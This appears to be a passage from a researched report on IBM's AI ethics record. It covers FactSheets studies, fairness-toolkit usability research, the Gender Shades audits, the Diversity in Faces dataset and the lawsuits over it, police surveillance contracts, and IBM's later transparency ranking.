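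Tailoring probably makes a FactSheet more useful to its readers, but it also makes the 2018 weakness worse. The supplier now chooses the questions as well as the metrics, so a customer comparing two suppliers may find that they answered different questions. Richards and colleagues expected common standards to emerge eventually.

### Trials of the method

The fullest test is a case study by three of the method's inventors. In *Evaluating a Methodology for Increasing AI Transparency*, Piorkowski, Richards and Hind (2022) followed an unnamed healthcare AI organisation as it tried the method over three months. They held 17 interviews with 16 people, six FactSheet writers and ten readers. The staff worked on four models and finished two FactSheets. One covered a set of models that help Medicaid fraud investigators search insurance policies, and the other covered a model that predicts the risk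 of death during a hospital stay.

In 16 of the 17 interviews, participants agreed that FactSheets were better than the organisation's earlier documentation. The main benefit was that FactSheets put in one place the information people had previously searched for in old files and meetings. A consultant could copy an approved description into a document for a client. In five of the seven interviews with writers, participants said the method had revealed information they needed to document but had not.

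The writers each spent between 6 and 24 hours on a FactSheet, for a total of 39 hours on the fraud models and 33 on the mortality model. The difficulty they mentioned most often was finding time to meet readers. One writer skipped the first step to save time, started from an example on IBM's website, and then had to rewrite much of the document.

Readers rated the finished FactSheets highly, but seven of the ten wanted more information. A regulatory specialist wanted to see the known risks and what the team had done about them. A researcher wanted definitions of bias and explainability. A business analyst could not tell whether the accuracy scores were good, and asked, "What's a good range? What's a bad range?"

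These results are good evidence that FactSheets help colleagues find information, but they may overstate the method's benefits. Participants judged it in front of its inventors and compared it with scattered files, not with another well-designed form. The readers were professionals such as product managers, data scientists and consultants, and none was a patient, so the study does not establish whether FactSheets inform the people a model affects.

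In an earlier experiment, reported in *Towards evaluating and eliciting high-quality documentation for intelligent systems*, Piorkowski, González and colleagues (2020) gave 19 model builders up to 20 minutes to document one aspect of a recent model. Seven worked without help, six saw example FactSheets, and six answered questions from the method about what a fictional reader would need. Three experts graded the results, and there was no significant difference between the groups. If anything, the builders who answered the questions may have done worse. With six or seven people in each group, the experiment could have missed a real benefit. The result does fit the experience of the writer who skipped the first step, since in both cases people worked without real readers.

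### Public FactSheets and IBM's product

In the same 2020 paper, Piorkowski and colleagues counted six FactSheets on IBM's public website, for an audio classifier, a breast cancer detector, an image caption generator, an object detector, a text sentiment classifier and a weather forecaster. The researchers asked 35 model builders to rate parts of these FactSheets. Some of the lowest marks went to the sections on when a model performs poorly, which a hospital would need when considering a cancer detector. On a scale from −2 to 2, the supporting evidence in those sections scored −0.8 for the weather forecaster, −1.0 for the breast cancer detector and −1.4 for the sentiment classifier. Only a handful of people rated each section, so the exact scores mean little.

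None of the six has the name of a commercial Watson service. The object detector came from an open-source catalogue that IBM ran for developers. It is unclear whether IBM ever published a FactSheet for a Watson product it sold. According to the OECD's *Use cases using the IBM Factsheets* (2023), the audio classifier's FactSheet took about a week of work, so effort alone would be a weak reason not to publish one, at least for simple services.

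IBM instead decided to sell FactSheets as part of Watson Studio, its software for building models. In December 2020, in the last weeks of Rometty's time as executive chairman, Dobrin (2020) announced on IBM's website that the company would add them during 2021. Clients would decide what to record, and the software would collect much of it automatically and produce reports for colleagues or regulators. Automatic collection would address a problem raised in the healthcare case study, where the FactSheet writers named the lack of tools for gathering facts as a key gap, and one described how much time she spent finding the right source.

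IBM states in its current documentation, *AI Factsheets*, that it no longer supports the software on its own and that customers must use it within watsonx.governance, a larger product for overseeing AI. It describes the factsheets as a record for "validators and approvers". According to an IBM help page, they can include accuracy, fairness metrics for chosen groups and changes in the data over time, and users can export them as a report.

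The purpose of FactSheets has therefore changed a lot since 2018. Arnold and colleagues wanted suppliers, which would include IBM, to release FactSheets so that customers could judge their services. IBM's clients use the product to keep records of the models they use, and they decide who sees those records. The records could be valuable in an audit, but a client can keep perfect ones without outsiders learning more about IBM's own AI.

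### How practitioners use the fairness toolkits

Independent researchers have paid more attention to AI Fairness 360. Deng, Nagireddy and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits*, watched people use it alongside Microsoft's Fairlearn. They recruited practitioners who had faced fairness problems at work but had never used a fairness toolkit, and 11 completed the study. Each first built a model to predict which Portuguese secondary-school pupils needed extra tutoring. Then, in an hour-long interview, they explored both toolkits and tried to apply one while thinking aloud.

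Nine of the 11 named sex as a sensitive feature. By the researchers' count, seven of them tried to make the model fair simply by removing or ignoring such features. This can even widen the gaps between groups, and none of the seven considered whether other features might stand in for the ones they removed.

The tools also influenced how people framed the problem. Of the seven participants who started by predicting a number, such as a pupil's grade, five switched to sorting pupils into categories once they saw that the toolkits handled this better. Someone then has to choose a cutoff, and a pupil just above it may get no help. Only two participants objected to letting the software determine the type of prediction.

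Most participants copied code from the tutorials' examples. Only one tried to work out what the choice of metric or sensitive feature would mean. Copying is normal in programming, but the code in a fairness tutorial reflects someone else's decisions about which groups to compare and which metric to use. The data scientist who took the 80% threshold from AI Fairness 360 had made a similar mistake.

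Some participants valued the IBM toolkit's references to research and its well-organised code, and one wanted to use it mainly to learn about fairness metrics. Eight of the 11 said that Fairlearn resembled scikit-learn, a popular machine-learning library, and participants thought this would make Fairlearn easier to add to their existing work.

Deng and colleagues also ran an anonymous survey, in which 56 people completed at least one section. Of the 31 who gave an applicable answer about whether their organisation had a defined process for fairness, five said yes, 15 said no and 11 were unsure. Separately, 14 of 24 respondents said they would look for the fastest available solution to a fairness problem. People who want the fastest solution are likely to copy an example without exploring other options, however many metrics a toolkit offers.

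The study watched only eleven first-time users, so it can't show how common these mistakes are, and people with more practice might avoid them. The researchers found their first participants through personal contacts, and most people who began the survey did not finish it. Many of the results were reported for both toolkits together, so the study is weak evidence that IBM's is worse than Microsoft's. It is still useful because the researchers watched people work, and the mistakes came from practitioners who already knew that fairness was a problem.

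Later research suggests that the confusion has continued. In *Applications and Challenges of Fairness APIs in Machine Learning Software*, Das, Uddin and colleagues (2025) examined 204 public code projects that used at least one of 13 fairness libraries, of which AI Fairness 360 had the most GitHub stars. They also analysed 4,212 posts about developers' problems with the libraries. Developers struggled to work out what fairness meant in their own setting and often asked which method to use. Public projects include many learning exercises and leave out companies' private code, so they are an imperfect guide to commercial practice. But *Software Fairness Testing in Practice* (2025), based on interviews with 22 practitioners, also found that definitions of fairness were hard to apply and that suitable tools were lacking.

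Company procedures seem to have improved more than understanding has. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of practitioners published up to August 2025. In the early studies, many participants had never tested for fairness, or had done so only after a public complaint. Since 2023, many participants have described established procedures at their companies, so the survey result of five in 31 is probably out of date. But training and support remain weak. The evidence is mostly what practitioners told interviewers, and only two of the 161 papers included controlled experiments. Five of the review's nine authors work at Microsoft Research, and Microsoft first developed Fairlearn.

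According to the review, many teams kept no record of their work on fairness or explainability before 2023, but some companies now count good documentation towards an employee's performance targets. Practitioners still complain that nobody is clearly responsible for documentation and that it goes out of date as models change. Some worry that it is becoming a compliance exercise.

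## Outside audits, reporting and lawsuits about IBM's own systems

IBM offered its AI Fairness 360 and FactSheets tools to other developers. Evidence about IBM's own AI comes mostly from academic auditors, journalists and plaintiffs, who usually picked a product because they suspected a problem. A Watson service that worked equally well for everyone would probably not have led to a news story or lawsuit. This evidence can therefore show what IBM did in particular cases, but not how often its products fell short of the principles.

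### The Gender Shades audit

In April and May 2017, a few months after Rometty's speech at Davos, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested a face-analysis service that IBM sold under the Watson name. Their paper, *Gender Shades*, compared it with services from Microsoft and the Chinese company Face++. Each service labels the face in a photograph as male or female.

Existing collections of test photographs included few darker-skinned women. In IJB-A, a US government benchmark, they were 4.4% of the people. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore built their own benchmark from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. These countries have many women in parliament and together cover a wide range of skin types. A dermatologist assigned each face to one of six skin types, which the researchers grouped into three lighter and three darker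 types. Darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of the new benchmark.

The table gives the percentage of each group that each service labelled wrongly.

| Service | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 | 12.1 |
| Face++ | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 | 10.0 |
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 | 6.3 |

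IBM's service mislabelled about 94 of the 271 darker-skinned women and about one of the 385 lighter-skinned men. Random guessing would mislabel half of each group. Buolamwini and Gebru describe their error rate as one minus the "positive predictive value", but their figures are consistent only if it is the share of each group that the service mislabelled, which is a different measure.

Any difference in quality between the African and European portraits cannot explain most of the gap in IBM's error rates. Buolamwini and Gebru checked this with the South African portraits, which were comparable in resolution to the European ones and included both darker-skinned and lighter-skinned people. IBM's error rate on these portraits was 33.1% for darker-skinned women and zero for lighter-skinned women. The researchers expected more errors on everyday pictures, because the official portraits had steady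 lighting and showed people facing the camera.

The audit is also relevant to Rometty's 2017 promise to disclose the main data and training methods behind IBM's AI. That spring, Buolamwini and Gebru found no mention of the training data and no results on existing gender benchmarks in the three companies' documentation. IBM may have told individual clients more, but developers could not have learned from the public documentation that IBM's service often failed on darker-skinned women.

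Unlike its competitors, IBM provided a confidence score with each label. The scores were close to 1 for lighter-skinned people and as low as about 0.75 for darker-skinned women, so a careful developer might have noticed a problem.

### IBM's new version and the re-audit

The auditors sent their results to the three companies in December 2017, in a paper that named none of them, and published the names in February 2018. All three companies then released new versions. Raji and Buolamwini tested the new versions on the same portraits in August 2018 for *Actionable Auditing* (2019). The gap in the table is the difference, in percentage points, between each service's error rates for the groups it handled worst and best.

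| Company | Days to a new version | Gap in May 2017 | Gap in August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 66 | 34.4 | 16.71 |
| Microsoft | 189 | 20.8 | 1.52 |
| Face++ | 190 | 33.7 | 3.6 |

IBM was by far the quickest to respond, but its new version improved the least and still mislabelled 16.97% of darker-skinned women. The other two companies took four months longer and nearly closed the gap, so IBM could have done much better with the methods of the time.

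Companies outside the original audit did no better than IBM. Amazon's error rate for darker-skinned women was 31.37%, and the rate for Kairos, a smaller company, was 22.50%. This suggests that the publicity pushed IBM to act. However, Raji and Buolamwini had no earlier results for Amazon or Kairos, so they could not tell whether either company had also improved.

IBM reported a much lower error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women. It had tested the service on its own replica of the benchmark, since the auditors had not shared theirs with any company, and it counted only the labels in which the service had at least 99% confidence. The auditors counted every label, so both results could be right. In an invented example, a service is at least 99% confident about 60 women out of 100 and gets two of them wrong, and it also gets 15 of the other 40 wrong. Its error rate is 3.3% by IBM's method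 and 17% by the auditors'.

IBM's method makes sense for a developer who discards uncertain labels, but it is a poor way to measure whether a service treats groups equally, because in 2017 the uncertain labels were concentrated among darker-skinned women. A fairer report would have included the share of each group that fell below the threshold. Still, the figure is evidence that IBM tested at least one product for bias. IBM's 2018 principles said it did such testing continually, although in this case outsiders had tested the product first.

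AI Fairness 360 came out a month after the re-audit and would have been of limited use here because IBM built it for data in tables, such as loan records, not images. It did once come with a tutorial on classifying faces by gender.

### Diversity in Faces

In January 2019 IBM released Diversity in Faces, a dataset of measurements from about a million photographs of faces. Merler, Ratha and colleagues (2019) explained in *Diversity in Faces* that face-recognition systems learn from collections in which some kinds of people are scarce. They argued that age, gender and skin colour are not enough to describe how faces differ, and wanted to give other researchers better ways to check whether a collection was balanced.

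IBM's researchers started with 100 million pictures from the photo-sharing site Flickr, which its owner, Yahoo, had released as a dataset in 2014. They kept photographs with a Creative Commons licence, which lets others reuse a work under certain conditions, and used software to find the faces. They discarded faces that were blurred, very small or turned away from the camera. For the rest, they computed ten sets of measurements, including distances between facial features, symmetry, skin colour, and estimates of age and gender.

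Merler and colleagues acknowledged that the million faces were not balanced, because Flickr's users do not represent humanity as a whole. They also wrote that the model they used to estimate age was "not likely to be fair", because its training data was narrow. The dataset was a means of studying diversity, and training a product on it would not by itself have made the product fair.

In March 2019, NBC News reported that IBM had used photos from Flickr to train facial recognition. IBM had not asked the photographers or the people in the photos, according to *Millions of Flickr Photos Were Scraped to Train Facial Recognition Software* (Price, 2019). Many photographers objected that they had never imagined such a use. IBM replied that the project was meant to make face recognition more accurate and was for research, not commercial purposes, according to *IBM trained facial recognition using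 Flickr images* (Axios, 2019).

IBM also offered to remove any picture at the request of the photographer or the person in it. People had to email links to the pictures, but IBM did not publish the names of the Flickr accounts it had drawn on, so they had no easy way to know which pictures to list. One woman interviewed by CBS News found her photographs, including one of a school friend's family, only because NBC had built a search tool. Robitzki, citing NBC, wrote in Futurism that IBM deleted only four of more than 1,000 pictures by another photographer.

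Removing a picture from IBM's copy of the dataset would not necessarily have removed it from the copies IBM had already sent out. IBM gave the dataset free to researchers who completed a questionnaire and agreed to use it only for non-commercial research and not to identify anyone. According to the US District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Order on Microsoft's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2022), a contractor for Microsoft obtained the dataset in February 2019 while working out how to compare face-recognition products, including one that Microsoft was considering acquiring. IBM let him have the data even though choosing a product to acquire looks more like business than research. He decided the pictures were unsuitable and went no further, but Microsoft later could not confirm where he had stored his copy.

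### The lawsuits

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act, an unusually strict law, requires companies to inform people and get a written release before collecting biometric data such as face scans. Illinois residents sued IBM under this law on 24 January 2020, according to *Class Action Accuses IBM of 'Flagrant Violations' of Illinois Biometric Privacy Law*. They sought up to $5,000 for each intentional violation and $1,000 for each negligent one, on behalf of everyone in the state whose face was in the dataset.

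IBM argued that the law excludes photographs. In September 2020 Judge Charles Kocoras rejected that argument and let most of the case continue, according to Biometric Update's *Six of eight claims in IBM biometric data privacy suit upheld*. He later agreed with IBM and dismissed several claims that duplicated others, as Biometric Update's *One biometric data privacy case dismissed, two more pared back by judges* reported. The two sides then agreed to end the case, according to the legal blog Inside Privacy, so the court never decided whether IBM had broken the law.

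The plaintiffs also sued companies that had obtained the dataset. Microsoft and Amazon won because their handling of it had too little connection to Illinois and their employees had not used it to improve the companies' products. A judge dismissed the case against Google in March 2024, but most of the plaintiffs' amended complaint survived. MLex's *Google reaches settlement in biometric privacy litigation over IBM data set* (October 2025) reported that Google had settled on unspecified terms.

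These results are a poor guide to how IBM would have fared at trial. IBM had made the face measurements itself, which put it in a weaker position than a company that merely downloaded them. But its researchers did all the work in New York, so IBM might have avoided liability on the same territorial ground as Microsoft. The agreed dismissal is neither an admission of wrongdoing nor a finding in IBM's favor.

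### Who owns the data?

Read narrowly, IBM's 2018 principle that data and insights belong to their creator protects IBM's clients, and the Flickr photographers were not clients. They had also chosen licences that allow reuse. In *IBM Diversity in Faces*, Harvey (2021) quotes Ryan Merkley, then head of Creative Commons, as saying that "fair use allows all types of content to be used freely". IBM's researchers checked each licence before downloading a picture, so they did not ignore the photographers' rights altogether.

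The heading suggests a broader reading, in which whoever takes a photograph creates the data. On that reading, IBM derived insights from photographers' data and distributed them without asking the photographers. IBM may also not have fully complied with the licences, since many require credit to the photographer and Harvey found no readable credits in the dataset. The dataset did contain web addresses for the pictures, and Creative Commons accepts a link to a page with the credit in some cases, but no court has decided whether IBM's addresses would be enough.

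The narrow reading fits the principle's wording better, so IBM probably did not break it. But under either reading, the principle does not protect the person in a photo, who is usually not its creator. One of the Illinois plaintiffs photographed strangers on the streets of Chicago and did not know most of their names. Even if IBM had asked his permission, he could not have consented for them. Harvey found "wedding", "family" and "party" among the most common tags in a sample of the dataset, which suggests that many people appeared in photos someone else had taken.

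### Police video in New York and Davao City

IBM had cited the face dataset as a sign of good conduct before releasing it. When journalists asked in September 2018 about its work for the New York City Police Department, the company replied that few others had adopted principles for trustworthy AI as early as it had, and that it was preparing annotations for more than a million images to address the lack of diverse training data. It declined to comment on its use of police footage.

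Type Investigations' *IBM Used NYPD Surveillance Footage to Develop Technology* (2018) was a joint investigation with The Intercept, based on confidential IBM documents and interviews with the technologists involved. IBM joined the NYPD's camera project as a subcontractor in 2007. Its software labelled people in video by traits such as clothing colour, so that police could search hours of footage for someone matching a description. By 2012 IBM was using footage of New Yorkers in the street and at subway turnstiles to develop searches by age, gender, hair colour, facial hair and skin tone. It released some of these search features in a product the following year.

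The police confirmed giving IBM video. They said they had tested the software on fewer than fifty cameras, told officers not to use the skin-tone search, and stopped using IBM's program in 2016. Rick Kjeldsen, a former IBM researcher who worked on the program, called this account misleading, saying IBM would not have developed the feature if the police had said they did not want it. Both sides had reason to shift responsibility, but they agree that IBM built the skin-tone search and had access to the cameras.

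A campus police force in California told Type Investigations that searching by physical features had helped detectives find two suspects in a sexual assault. Police already circulate descriptions that mention skin colour, and the software makes the search faster. Civil-liberties lawyers worried that after a terrorist attack, for instance, police could quickly pick out everyone on camera who looked a certain way and question them.

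Much of this work predates the principles, and some predates Rometty's tenure. It matters more that in 2017, the year she spoke at Davos, IBM released a version that could label people in body-camera video as "Asian", "Black" or "White". According to the police, IBM had already offered them an upgrade that could search by ethnicity, and they had refused it because of that feature. A customer had therefore objected on ethical grounds before IBM withdrew the product. The secrecy also fits badly with IBM's promise to make clear when and for what purposes it applies AI, even if the police wanted it. Kjeldsen said he was bothered most by being unable to tell anyone about the work.

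In March 2019, *Inside the Video Surveillance Program IBM Built for Philippine Strongman Rodrigo Duterte* (Joseph, 2019) reported on a similar sale to Davao City in the Philippines. IBM sold the city video analytics software in 2012, Rometty's first year as chief executive. Human Rights Watch had by then found evidence linking the city's police to death squads that targeted alleged drug dealers. IBM's promotional documents confirmed that the city used the technology in drug enforcement. IBM would not say whether it had looked into human rights before the sale.

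IBM announced on 23 April 2019 that it was withdrawing the video product without a replacement. Type Investigations' *IBM Withdraws Video Analytics Surveillance Product Following Media Scrutiny* (2019) cites the trade publication IPVM, which attributed the decision to the media coverage and poor sales. IBM gave no public reason, so the withdrawal is weak evidence that its principles or AI Ethics Board had any effect.

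### The withdrawal from facial recognition

In June 2020, Arvind Krishna decided that IBM would stop offering general-purpose facial recognition. In a letter to members of Congress, he also opposed using such technology for mass surveillance and racial profiling. IBM shut down the service that Gender Shades had tested. Amazon promised only to stop police use of its product for a year, and Microsoft promised only to wait for a federal law before selling to the police.

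In 2023, The Verge and Liberty Investigates reported that IBM had signed a contract worth about $70 million to develop a biometrics platform for the British government, with facial recognition for police and immigration officials. IBM answered that the system was not general-purpose, could not process video and was not for mass surveillance. Such a system is consistent with the exact words of Krishna's 2020 letter, since matching a suspect's photograph against a police database is a specific use. Critics who shared the common impression that the letter announced a complete exit from facial recognition had overlooked the word "general-purpose", which left IBM room for this kind of contract.

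### Disclosure of training data, then and now

Watson for Oncology, the cancer adviser that Rometty used as her example at Davos, is a good test of IBM's promise to disclose how it trained its systems. In July 2018 the medical news site STAT reported on internal IBM documents from 2017 in which the company's own specialists described "unsafe and incorrect" treatment recommendations. Doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a New York cancer hospital, had trained the system largely on hypothetical patients instead of real cases. STAT did not report that any patient was harmed. IBM had partly kept its promise by openly advertising the hospital's role, which identified the main source of expertise. But a hospital in India or Thailand would also need to know whether the training cases were real, and STAT's reporters got that information from leaked documents.

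IBM's recent record on disclosure is much better. In the 2025 edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, academic researchers scored 13 companies on 100 questions about how they build and release their large AI models and what happens after release. IBM came first with 95 points, while the average was about 41. Unlike the audits and news stories, the index applies the same questions to every company, whether or not anyone has complained about it. IBM's score is for its Granite language models under Krishna, more than five years after Rometty stepped down as chief executive, and not for the Watson services of her time. The index measures only disclosure, so a company can score well with a model that treats some groups badly if it publishes the results.
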